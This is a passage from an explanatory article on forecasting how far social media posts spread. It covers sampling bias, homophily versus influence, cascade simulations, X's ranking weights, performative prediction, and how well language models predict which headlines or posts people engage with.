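Keeping two non-reposters per post also inflates the repost rate more for some posts than for others, which no single value of *w* can correct. Suppose another author has 10,000 followers, 50 of whom repost. The true rate is again 0.5%, but the rate in the training data is 50/52, or 96%. The model may therefore learn to give this author's followers a higher repost probability than the librarian's, although they are no more likely to repost. Keeping a fixed *share* of the non-reposters would avoid this.

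Qian and colleagues have the opposite problem because they balanced the examples for each tweet separately. About half the examples for every tweet are positive, whether three people reacted to it or 300. This removes most of the evidence that one tweet was more popular than another, so the model can still learn which people a tweet appeals to but has little chance to learn which tweets appeal to more people.

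Experiments on data unrelated to social media confirm that a model's AUC is a poor guide to its calibration. Liu compared training methods on five public datasets. Discarding examples until the two classes were equal in size lowered the average AUC only from 0.850 to 0.839, but it raised the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 5 to 19 percentage points. On the most lopsided dataset, with 70 negative examples for every positive one, the gap rose from 1 to 40 points.

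Liu attributes the 40 points mainly to the tiny training set, of about 50 examples, left after the discarding. The evidence is a second model, trained on an equally small sample, which did just as badly. But that sample was also half positive, so it had the same false base rate. Comparing the two models therefore can't show how much each cause contributed.

Another possible repair is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the outcomes in data set aside for the purpose. It worked well in Liu's tests, but Liu used it after adding artificial examples rather than discarding real ones. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) show in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that it can fail after real examples are discarded. They advise using it only if it would also have worked for a model trained on all the data.

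Negative sampling also inflates some accuracy scores. The Weibo data that Qiu and colleagues used had about 300 non-reposters for each reposter, and they reduced this to three. On the reduced data, DeepInf had a precision of 49% and a recall of 76%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 27% of the non-reposters. With 300 non-reposters per reposter, the same error rate would produce about 81 false alarms for each reposter, and the precision would be just under 1%. The real figure could differ, because Qiu and colleagues kept only users with three or more active neighbours, and the 300-to-1 ratio may not hold for them. Wang and Wang tested their model on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and they acknowledge that this does not reproduce the real proportions. Their network has about a million unlinked pairs for every linked one.

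Even after a perfect correction, followers who never saw the post are counted as having declined to repost it. If only 200 of the librarian's 1,000 followers see a post and two of them repost it, the rate is 0.2% per follower but 1% per viewer. The rate per follower is good enough for a forecast as long as the feed keeps showing posts to the same share of followers. If the feed starts showing the librarian's posts to twice as many followers, the forecast will be too low.

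### Similar friends and influential friends

Suppose Ann follows Ben and often reposts things shortly after he does. Ben may be influencing Ann. They may also both care about libraries, which could be why Ann follows Ben. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties *homophily*.

The distinction makes little difference to a simple forecast. If Ben's reposts predict Ann's, an estimator can use them whatever the reason. The distinction matters when somebody acts on the prediction, for instance by asking Ben to share a post so that Ann will too. If Ann reposts only because of her own interest in libraries, asking Ben will do very little to get her to repost.

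Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem using the old question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because both love thrills, which is why they became friends, or because the bridge is collapsing. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

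Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone can't generally separate influence from similarity if some unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do. Suppose Ian's friend Joey has jumped off bridges. Those jumps are evidence that Joey loves thrills. Since friends tend to be alike, they are also evidence that Ian does, and so that he will jump too. Joey's behaviour thus predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him.

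One-way follows don't reliably reveal influence. If Ann follows Ben but he doesn't follow her, his behaviour may predict hers better than hers predicts his, even if he doesn't influence her. Shalizi and Thomas found this asymmetry in a simulated network without any influence. It can arise when the people who attract followers differ systematically from those who follow them.

Mistaking similarity for influence can cause large errors. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) examines how a mobile service spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. It compares users whose friends had adopted the service with similar users whose friends had not, matching them on 46 recorded characteristics. By this measure, earlier methods had overestimated influence by 300 to 700%, and similarity explained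 more than half of the apparent contagion. Shalizi and Thomas point out that matching can account only for recorded characteristics, so some of the remaining apparent influence may also be due to similarity.

A randomised experiment avoids the problem. In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Rosenn and colleagues (2012) randomly hid some links that people's friends had shared on Facebook and checked whether those people shared them anyway. Anyone who shared a hidden link must have found it some other way. The difference in sharing rates between people who were shown the links and people who weren't is therefore the effect of seeing a friend's post.

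Such an experiment can also show how well statistical adjustment works. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, compared observational estimates with a large Facebook experiment. A simple comparison overstated the effect of friends by 320%. Adjusting for age, sex and similar facts barely helped. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the error, leaving the estimate about 29% too high. A model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%.

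A detailed history of what people shared before seems to capture most of the relevant similarity, at least on Facebook, although Shalizi and Thomas are right that no amount of data guarantees a correct answer. This helps anyone with Facebook's records, but researchers outside the company rarely have data on 3,700 past behaviours for each user.

They may be able to make better use of the history they do have. *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and colleagues, 2020) used machine learning to infer users' preferences from their past choices, then compared users with similar preferences. Matching users this way reduced the apparent influence of friends more than matching them on the past choices themselves did. The user lists in Zhao and colleagues' model also come from past behaviour, so they could perhaps be used to match users in the same way.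 At present the model uses them only to predict reposts, and a high probability can mean either that the follower is influenced by the author or that the two like the same things.

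## From single reposts to total spread

Zhao and colleagues estimate the size of a cascade from repost probabilities by simulating the spread with the *independent cascade model*, which Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) popularized in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*.

### The independent cascade model

The model is a short program:

1. Mark the author as a new sharer.
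2. Give each new sharer one chance to pass the post to each follower who has not shared it yet. The follower reposts with a fixed probability, which can differ from one pair of accounts to the next.
3. Make the followers who reposted the new sharers. The old ones get no more chances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nobody, then count everyone who shared the post.

Suppose Ann and Ben follow the librarian, Cleo follows both Ann and Ben, and Dan follows Cleo. For each chance, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the follower reposts if the number is below the repost probability. One run might go like this:

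| Follower | Sees the post from | Repost probability | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | The librarian | 0.5 | 0.31 | Reposts |
| Ben | The librarian | 0.2 | 0.64 | Does not repost |
| Cleo | Ann | 0.4 | 0.22 | Reposts |
| Cleo | Ben | 0.4 | None | No chance, because Ben did not repost |
| Dan | Cleo | 0.5 | 0.81 | Does not repost |

The librarian, Ann and Cleo make up a cascade of size three. In 40% of runs (0.5 × 0.8), Ann and Ben both ignore the post, which ends the cascade at once. All five people take part in about 3% of runs.

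This network is small enough to work out the exact average. Ann reposts in 50% of runs and Ben in 20%. The route through Ann fails to reach Cleo 80% of the time and the route through Ben fails 92% of the time, so Cleo reposts in 1 − 0.8 × 0.92 = 26.4% of runs. Dan reposts in half of those, or 13.2%. Adding these four figures, plus 1 for the librarian, gives an expected size of about 2.1.

A direct calculation of this kind has to cover every combination of links that do and don't pass the post on. Five links have 32 combinations, and 300 links have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. For real networks, programs therefore average the results of random runs.

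Zhao and colleagues' repost probabilities don't fit the later rounds very well. When Cleo sees the librarian's post because Ann reposted it, the chance that Cleo reposts it too may depend on what Cleo thinks of both the librarian and Ann, but Zhao and colleagues' formula can include only one of them.

### Small errors, large differences

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of further reposts that each repost causes. If R is 0.5, the original post leads to half a repost on average, that half leads to a quarter, and so on. As long as R is below 1 and stays the same from round to round, the expected size of the cascade is

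1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

An R of 0.8 gives an expected size of 5, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.95 gives 20. If everyone who shares a post has 500 followers, each with a 0.18% chance of reposting, R is 0.9. Raising that chance to 0.19%, which is one more repost per 10,000 followers, raises R to 0.95 and doubles the expected size.

If the chance is 0.17%, the expected size falls only to 6.7, so errors in the two directions don't cancel out. An estimator that gives 0.17% half the time and 0.19% the other half has the right repost probability on average, but its forecasts average 13.3 when the correct expected size is 10.

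For most posts, R is low and such errors hardly change the forecast. Raising R from 0.20 to 0.25 increases the expected size from 1.25 to 1.33. Errors in R affect the forecast most for posts that spread widely, which are the ones people most want to predict.

Once R passes 1, the formula no longer applies, and the simulated cascade can grow until it runs out of people. Inflated repost probabilities are therefore especially harmful. If negative sampling turns a true rate of 0.5% into 33%, R rises from 0.5 to 33 for accounts with 100 followers. The simulation would then reach most of the network for almost any post, so two very different drafts would get nearly the same forecast.

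### Twenty runs

The average of a few random runs is also noisy, and the noise grows quickly as R approaches 1. If the number of reposts that each repost causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for many small independent chances, the variance of the cascade size is R/(1 − R)³. The "typical error" in this table is the standard error of the average:

| R | Expected size | Typical error with 20 runs | Runs needed for a typical error of 10% |
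|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.2 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.7 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19.5 | 1,900 |

Zhao and colleagues averaged 20 runs per post. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos used 10,000 for each group of starting accounts that they tested.

The table is optimistic because it assumes that everybody has a similar number of followers. Suppose one of the librarian's followers is a journalist who has a 1% chance of reposting, which would bring 1,000 more reposts. The journalist raises the expected size from 4 to 14. In 82% of batches of 20 runs, the journalist never reposts and the estimate is about 4. In most of the other batches, the journalist reposts once and the estimate is about 54, so almost no batch gives an estimate near 14.

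An author comparing two drafts could therefore get 4 for one and 54 for the other even if the drafts were identical. Using the same random numbers for both would help, because a lucky draw for the journalist would usually raise both results. Zhao and colleagues mainly compare ways of prompting a language model and average over many posts, which removes some of the noise, but an author choosing between two drafts has only one number for each.

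### Too many giant cascades

More runs would show more precisely what happens in the model, but the model itself can be wrong. Researchers have simulated a simple version of it, with the same repost probability for everyone, on Twitter's follower network. Węgrzycki and colleagues cite a comparison in which 1.34% of the simulated cascades included more than 2,500 accounts, compared with 0.008% of the real ones. In their own simulation, cascades either stayed below 100 accounts or became enormous, while real cascades also came in sizes in between.

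Węgrzycki and colleagues argue that the follower network is the wrong network for modelling how posts spread. In retweets from May 2013, they found a hierarchy in which popular accounts almost never retweeted unpopular ones. They therefore proposed a model in which posts travel only from better-connected accounts to less connected ones, and proved that its cascade sizes follow a power law, as real ones roughly do. But in the basic version of the model, cascades become half as common with each doubling of size, while in their Twitter data they become about five times rarer, so the model predicts far too many large cascades.

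Unlike a single probability for everyone, learned repost probabilities could reproduce some of this hierarchy, since a celebrity who never reposts small accounts should get a very low probability for the librarian's post. But this works only if the training data include enough posts that the celebrity did not repost, and Zhao and colleagues kept just two non-reposters per post.

### Crowded feeds

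In the independent cascade model, a repost has a chance of being reposted by each follower, however much else that follower has to read. *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (Sreenivasan, Chan and colleagues, 2015) simulates 10,000 users who read only the newest posts in their feeds. At each step, a random user becomes active, sometimes writes a new post, and then reposts each item in their feed with a fixed probability. New items push the oldest ones out of the feed.

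A post's overall chance of being reposted by a user depends on how many times the user opens the feed before the post disappears. If the chance is 10% per visit, a post that stays in the feed for three visits has a 27% chance of being reposted (1 − 0.9³), and a post that disappears before the first visit has none. When users read only two posts per visit, cascades always died out, however high the repost probability. When users read more posts per visit, cascades could go viral at lower repost probabilities.

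A repost probability therefore depends partly on what else people are posting. A model trained in a quiet week may overestimate the spread of a library post on election night. Sreenivasan and colleagues also examined about 3 million tweets from around the 2014 Super Bowl and found that some hashtags had much fatter tails than others, in line with different values of R. They had no follower data, so they inferred connections from who mentioned whom, and they compared only four hashtags. The tweets are consistent with a viral threshold but are a weak test of limited attention.

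### Seeing it twice

If Ann and Ben both repost, the model assumes Cleo has two independent 40% chances of reposting, so her overall chance is 64%. A real person's chance can be higher or lower.

Some people act only after seeing several others act. If Cleo needs to see the post from both Ann and Ben, her chance of reposting falls from 26.4% to at most 10%, because both of them repost in only 10% of runs. Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg (2011), in *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, found that repeated exposure had an unusually large effect on whether Twitter users adopted politically controversial hashtags. But someone who sees a hashtag from many friends probably resembles those friends, and might have adopted it without seeing their posts.

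Centola (2010) avoided the problem in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* by randomly assigning volunteers to positions in artificial networks. Membership of a health forum spread to 54% of people in networks where contacts tended to share other contacts, and to 38% in networks with random links. The independent cascade model would tend to predict the opposite, because overlapping contacts often reach the same people instead of new ones. But joining a forum takes more effort than reposting, so people may need less encouragement to repost.

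The model's second error is to treat Ann's and Ben's reposts as independent chances for Cleo to repost. If Cleo ignored Ann's repost because libraries don't interest them, they will probably ignore Ben's too, so the model overestimates the total. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos also studied a *linear threshold model*, in which a person acts once enough contacts have acted, but it doesn't fix this error.

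### One big broadcast or a long chain

A post can spread widely through a long chain of people passing it on, as in an epidemic, which is what "going viral" suggests. It can also reach the same size through a single broadcast, when an account with a huge following shares it and many of its followers repost it directly.

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) measured the difference using *structural virality*, the average number of steps between two accounts in a cascade. If 99 people repost directly from one author, most pairs of accounts are two steps apart, by way of the author, and the average is 1.98. If the same 100 accounts form a single chain, the average is 33.7.

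Goel and colleagues found that structural virality was typically low in about a billion Twitter cascades, even in the larger ones. A cascade's size depended largely on the size of its biggest single broadcast. Some popular posts did spread through many generations of reposts, and the study found nearly every mixture of broadcast and multi-generation spread. A simple contagion model reproduced several of the results but not this variety.

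An estimator that gets the average repost probability right can therefore still miss most large cascades. The forecast for the librarian's post depends heavily on whether the journalist's chance of reposting it is 1% or 0.1%. That probability is also one of the hardest to learn, because the journalist has probably never reposted the librarian before.

### When software chooses the audience

All these models assume that a post travels along the follower network, but a ranked feed also shows it to strangers. According to X's description of the code it released in 2023, about half of the posts in the "For You" feed came from accounts the user followed. Several systems found the rest elsewhere. One recorded which users had interacted with which posts and used those links to find new ones. Another suggested accounts to follow, along with their posts. A neural network then ranked the candidate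 posts.

The ranking formula was already a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the weights were not in the code, because the company changed them too often. In the first published version, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted 27 times as much, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* Soon afterwards, Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed a reply weight of 13.5, half the old one.

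A change like this can reorder a feed even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose the model predicts these reactions from one user:

| | Like | Retweet | Reply | Score, replies at 27 | Score, replies at 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 5% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.251 | 0.143 |
| Post B | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.228 | 0.174 |

Post A ranks higher under the old weights and post B under the new ones.

X has since replaced the system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the company published new code on 20 January 2026, after Elon Musk promised updates every four weeks. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the release "redacted". xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026) describes a May update that let outsiders run the search and ranking steps together. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки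 ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", 2026) reports that X released the working weights on 13 August.

Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of the AI model Claude, listed many of the current weights in December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Reply from a mutual follower to an original post | 20 |
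| Following the author | 4 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.274 |
| Bookmark | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights apply to predicted probabilities, so a post can lose points without anyone reporting it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report cancels out a 33% chance of a like. The librarian's post can lose part of its audience because the software predicts that a few people will dislike it.

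According to Mick's reading of the code, X also tests some new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to strangers who read the post's language. The test lasts for the first two hours or 200 views, and early likes help decide which posts are tested. A few likes can therefore bring the librarian an audience of strangers without a single repost. The independent cascade model does not account for likes.

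### Learning the platform's rules by accident

An outside estimator learns repost rates per follower, which depend partly on how widely the feed shows each kind of post.

Suppose X shows the librarian's posts to 40% of followers if they contain a question and to 20% if they don't, because questions tend to attract replies. In both cases 1% of viewers repost. The estimator learns repost rates of 0.4% and 0.2% per follower, and correctly predicts that questions spread further. If X then stops favouring questions, both kinds of post reach 20% of followers, but the estimator still predicts twice as many direct reposts for questions.

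The error grows with each round. If R was 0.9 for questions under the old policy, halving the number of viewers at every step lowers R to 0.45, and the expected size falls from 10 to 1.8.

X changes its policy often enough for this to matter. Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" fell in four steps from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. Copying a link was worth 40 likes according to Antipov's August headline, but about 28 according to the December figures.

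Some ranking changes contradict what an estimator has probably learned. Tan and colleagues found that tweets asking people to share them got more retweets than matched tweets that did not. X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and according to its description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because the last switch is not in the public code. If it is active, a model trained on older posts will recommend wording that X now penalises.

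Mick found another rule, switched off in the code, that would cut the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 70% if the post had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. The prominent accounts in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* averaged about 17 reposts per 100 likes, and politicians more than 20. If X turned the rule on, a post that followers were unusually keen to repost could lose much of its audience among non-followers.

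Ranking also favours some authors over others. Narayanan explains that in 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, although the effect on their reach could have been smaller or larger. An estimator trained on those posts would have attributed the effect of this paid boost to the subscribers' writing or their fans. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, found that the ranked feed showed more posts by conservatives and activists and made traditional news outlets less prominent (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). Anyone fitting a model to reposts alone could easily mistake the news outlets' lower exposure for a lack of interest among readers.

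None of these sources tested an influence estimator before and after a policy change, so it is unknown how much accuracy an estimator would lose. One that models exposure separately, as Pisani and colleagues do, should be easier to repair, because a new ranking policy changes who sees a post more than it changes what viewers do with it. Running X's published ranker is only a partial solution, because an outsider would also need the platform history of each of the librarian's followers to score a post for them.

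### Forecasts that change the outcome

X's predictions affect the reactions they predict. If the model predicts that a follower will like a post, the feed is more likely to show it, giving the follower a chance to like it. If the model wrongly predicts no interest, the feed may never show the post, and X will have no recorded reaction that could correct the mistake.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this situation and developed a theory of it in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Economic forecasts and traffic predictions can also be performative.

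Suppose a post would get 2 reposts without a forecast, and each repost in the forecast brings enough extra exposure to cause another half a repost. The outcome is then 2 plus half the forecast, so a forecast of 2 leads to 3 reposts. A model retrained on that result forecasts 3, which leads to 3.5 reposts, and the next forecast of 3.5 leads to 3.75. With further retraining, both the forecast and the outcome approach 4, where they are equal.

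Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point *performatively stable*, because retraining on the data that the model produces no longer changes the model. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the error measure is sufficiently well behaved. If each forecast repost instead caused 1.5 more reposts, forecasts would go from 2 to 5 to 9.5 and keep growing.

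The stable forecast of 4 is perfectly accurate, but it is twice what the post would get without a forecast. So we can't tell from accuracy alone whether a platform's model identifies posts people want to share or makes some posts popular by promoting them.

An outside estimator affects how far posts spread only when people act on its forecasts. This happens when an advertiser pays to promote the drafts with the highest scores, or when so many authors follow its advice that readers tire of the recommended style.

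Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish a stable model from one that has the lowest possible error once the effects of its own forecasts are included. The second kind may be no better for users. For example, if a feed hid every post that was forecast to get zero reposts, a model could achieve perfect accuracy by forecasting zero for every post.

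## Language models as stand-ins for the audience

The librarian could also ask a chatbot instead of using the repost records. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Researchers have used them in place of an audience in three ways. Some show a model two posts and ask which will spread further. Some have it reason about a post's appeal and then turn that reasoning into a number. Others give many copies of a model different profiles, such as "retired teacher, follows local politics", and record how each simulated user reacts.

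This method doesn't require a follower network or a history of past reposts, so it works even for a new account. There is also some reason to expect good results, since the online text used to train language models includes many posts with their replies, and plenty of advice on writing headlines.

### Asking which post will do better

In *RLIE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of tweets by the same author on the same topic, as Tan and colleagues had in 2014. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3.2 directly which tweet got more retweets, it was right 63.5% of the time. When they first showed it a few pairs with the answers, its accuracy fell to 57.7%.

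They then had the model read 20 solved pairs and propose rules, for example that tweets with dramatic framing get more retweets. For each training pair, the model judges whether each rule favours the first tweet, favours the second or doesn't apply. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each rule. The pairs that the regression gets most wrong go back to the language model, which suggests better rules. The process repeats, keeping at most ten rules. This raised the accuracy to 65.7%, or 66.5% with another model, Qwen3-235B. Tan and colleagues had also reached 66.5% with word counts and hand-made features, although the test pairs may differ.

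DeepSeek was better at applying single rules than at combining them. When it received the rules with their weights and made the final choice itself, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. It was also badly calibrated when it had the rules but had to answer with a single word. Its probabilities then differed from the observed rates by 48 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the logistic regression. A model that is always certain and right 64% of the time would be off by only 36 points, so the one-word format probably made DeepSeek less accurate as well as overconfident.

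Newer models do somewhat better, at least on headlines. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used 2,892 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy archive. Both headlines in a pair ran with the same article and picture, but their click rates clearly differed. Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, picked the headline with the higher click rate 72.1% of the time. On a subset of 600 pairs, more reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 73.7%.

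The wording of the question affects accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, was right 68.0% of the time when asked which headline got the higher click rate, and 65.5% when asked which one it would click as a reader. For the still smaller Haiku 5.5, the figures were 61.4% and 51.1%, the latter barely above chance. When Jung and An swapped the order of the two headlines, Sonnet changed its answer on 28% of the pairs. It was right 75.0% of the time on the pairs where it gave the same answer both times, so it is worth asking twice, once in each order.

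The models also misjudged the effect of question marks. Upworthy headlines with a question mark tended to have lower click rates than versions without one. Opus underweighted this pattern by more than half, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, favoured the headlines with question marks. In one pair, both models chose "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" The other headline, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree", had more than four times its click rate.

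### Small models trained on real clicks

When Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B which headline it would click, it was right on only 53.7% of the headline pairs. Training the same model on the clicks from earlier Upworthy tests raised its accuracy to 86.5%. A model less than a tenth of its size reached 83.2% with similar training, well ahead of Opus, and even a simple classifier using sentence embeddings reached 74.7%. Upworthy readers' choices were evidently easier to learn from their clicks than from general text.

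These results also suggest that the effect of wording is more predictable than Gligorić and colleagues' results with eleven simple features implied. The comparison is loose, because Jung and An used the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each test. Picking the best of all the headlines in a test, about four on average, is harder. The trained model did so 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing.

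Training used 7,537 sets of headlines, and accuracy fell to 77.8% when it used only a quarter of them. An author like the librarian doesn't have an archive like this, so asking a general model may still be the best option.

Training helps less when the model is given a reader's past behavior. In a test with news articles, Sonnet had to pick the one a reader clicked, and guessing would have been right 21.8% of the time. Sonnet was right 28.7% of the time without the reader's history and 38.1% with it. On 3,000 new cases with history, Sonnet and the trained model were practically tied, at 38.6% and 38.1%. This is encouraging for estimating repost probabilities, because many followers have a public history that a model could use.

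*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* by Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) is another comparison of small trained models with large general ones. The task was to predict which of two comments on climate videos got more likes. The study highlights an accuracy of 88% for BERTimbau, a small model of Brazilian Portuguese trained on the task, and 81% for GPT-4.1. But the two figures come from different tests:

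| Pairs of comments | BERTimbau | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, text only | 88% | 75% |
| Same video, text only | 84% | 77% |
| Same video, with information about the video | 83% | 81% |
| Similar length, text only | 49% | 69% |
| Similar length, with information about the video | 76% | 76% |

On random pairs, the small model led by 13 points, not 7. The lead nearly vanished for comments on the same video once both models had information about that video. The fall to 49% on comments of similar length suggests that BERTimbau had relied heavily on length. However, another small model, DeBERTa, did the reverse and fell from 75% to 49% when it received the video information, so some of these training runs may have failed.

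### From reasoning to a number

Predicting a number is harder for a language model than choosing between two posts. For *Forecasting the Buzz*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 7,532 hashtags that trended on Weibo in late 2024 and tried to predict how many views each would get. They trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the rest.

When GPT-4o was asked directly for a number, its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the actual views, which is close to useless. CatBoost, a standard program that combines many decision trees, reached 0.33 using an embedding of the hashtag. Xu and colleagues then had a language model write a short analysis of each hashtag's topic, likely audience and posting time, and CatBoost made its forecasts from an embedding of the hashtag and analysis together. With analyses by OpenAI's o3-mini, the correlation rose to 0.39.

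Adding the analyses to CatBoost reduced the size of its errors much less. Converted from logarithms, the typical error was a factor of about 5 for GPT-4o, 2.82 for CatBoost alone, and 2.77 for CatBoost with the analyses.

One of the hashtags, about the singer Cyndi Wang, got about 54 million views. A conventional model predicted 8 million, and one given the written analysis predicted 36 million. The analysis included the fact that Wang is an entertainer with an active fanbase, which is not clear from the few words of the hashtag. Supplying such background seems a better use of a language model than having it predict the number of views. Sahu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini did worst when forecasting the growth of threads without examples, and that a network trained for the task consistently beat the language models they adapted.

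### Memory or judgement

A language model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. The Upworthy archive has been public for years, and the site published only the winning headlines, so a model that recognises a headline could pick the winner without predicting how readers would respond.

Jung and An tested whether Qwen3-8B had memorized the headlines by giving it the first half of 600 of them. It completed only one exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. They did not test Opus or Sonnet, which may remember more. If those models do, 72% is too high an estimate of how well they can judge a new headline.

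The hashtag study by Xu and colleagues is partly protected against memorization because it used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, before any of the hashtags trended. Memorized outcomes therefore can't explain why the model's analyses raised CatBoost's correlation from 0.33 to 0.38.

### Too much explaining

*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a common complaint about chatbots, that they write tidy, thorough prose nobody would share. The study used 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit.

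Vote counts depend heavily on how many people saw the question, so the researchers ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question and divided the ranking into four levels of engagement. For 900 of the questions, they asked language models to write an answer for each level. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored both the human and the model-written answers on three qualities. *Logic* covers claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning, *affect* covers emotions and values, and *expression* covers framing, metaphor and memorable phrases.

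These are the rank correlations between each quality and the engagement level for the 565 subjective questions, with DeepSeek as the writer:

| Quality | Real answers | Answers written by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Affect | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Expression | 0.22 | 0.54 |

When asked for a more popular answer, DeepSeek added more reasoning, but real answers with more reasoning got slightly fewer votes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models overrate logic and give too little weight to affect and expression. This is true only in relative terms, since DeepSeek increased all three qualities much more steeply than the real votes warrant, and affect has almost no correlation with real votes.

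Language models also did poorly as judges of the real answers. None of the four models tested picked the most popular of four answers more than 16.4% of the time, while random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Ties may have counted against them, because Claude, the judge with the lowest error, ordered the answers slightly better than chance overall. As with the rules about tweets, the language model's reading of the text was useful once its poor weighting was replaced. A small predictor built on DeepSeek's scores for the three qualities found the most popular answer 43.5% of the time.

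Zhang and colleagues propose a correction in which a program finds passages that explain too much and has a language model replace them with more natural text, without changing the answer's position or facts. On average, this closed 54.4% of the measured gap between artificial and real answers. But that gap is a distance between scores from the same system that chose which passages to rewrite. Training a predictor on the corrected answers and testing how well it ranks real ones is more informative. Its rank correlation was 0.19, up from −0.07 without the correction but still weak. The researchers did not post the rewritten answers, so nobody knows whether they would get more votes.

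One hundred students compared artificial answers with real ones. Most of the students preferred the artificial answer in 60.4% of the comparisons before the correction and 67.4% after it, but the difference was within the margin of error. So people also favour the polished answer when a researcher asks them to choose. The low votes for such answers on real sites could reflect a difference between what people say and what they do, or other influences on votes, such as who answered first.

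### A panel of simulated readers

Asking a model to answer as several different readers should, in theory, capture differences that a single answer misses. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, tried this on 188 Upworthy headline tests that each had a clear winner. The model rated every headline three times as each of ten simulated readers, whose profiles were inspired by the demographics of American social media users. For comparison, it also rated every headline 30 times as a generic reader.

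The panel did worse. With GPT-4.1, it picked the winning headline 42.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the generic reader. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 39.1% and 54.8%. These results show that adding profiles can make a forecast worse, but they may not apply to all panels. Maiorano did not isolate a cause, and a less controlled comparison on Reddit posts favoured the panel.

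Simulated people also match real individuals poorly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* by Chen (2026) tested four models on two large surveys, describing each respondent by demographic facts. None of the models predicted individual answers better than the best conventional method. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises 19 studies by Peng and colleagues that used much richer data to build "digital twins" of particular people. The twins' answers correlated with those people's answers at about 0.2 on average, or 4% of the variance. The twins also varied less than real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports the same problem from several other studies.

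Simulating followers with too little variation is a serious problem for predicting reposts, because most reposts may come from a few keen followers. Suppose 990 of the librarian's followers each have a 0.1% chance of reposting and ten library enthusiasts each have a 20% chance. We would expect about three direct reposts, two of them from the enthusiasts. If a new draft doubles the enthusiasts' chance, the expected total rises to about five. A simulated audience of 1,000 typical followers has no enthusiasts, so it would miss the change. If the simulation records only each user's most likely action, it predicts zero reposts for both drafts.

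Adding more copies of the same model doesn't solve this, because averaging tends to cancel only the errors that differ from one simulated user to the next. If the model overrates question marks, for example, every copy will do the same, and averaging won't correct it.

### Networks of simulated users

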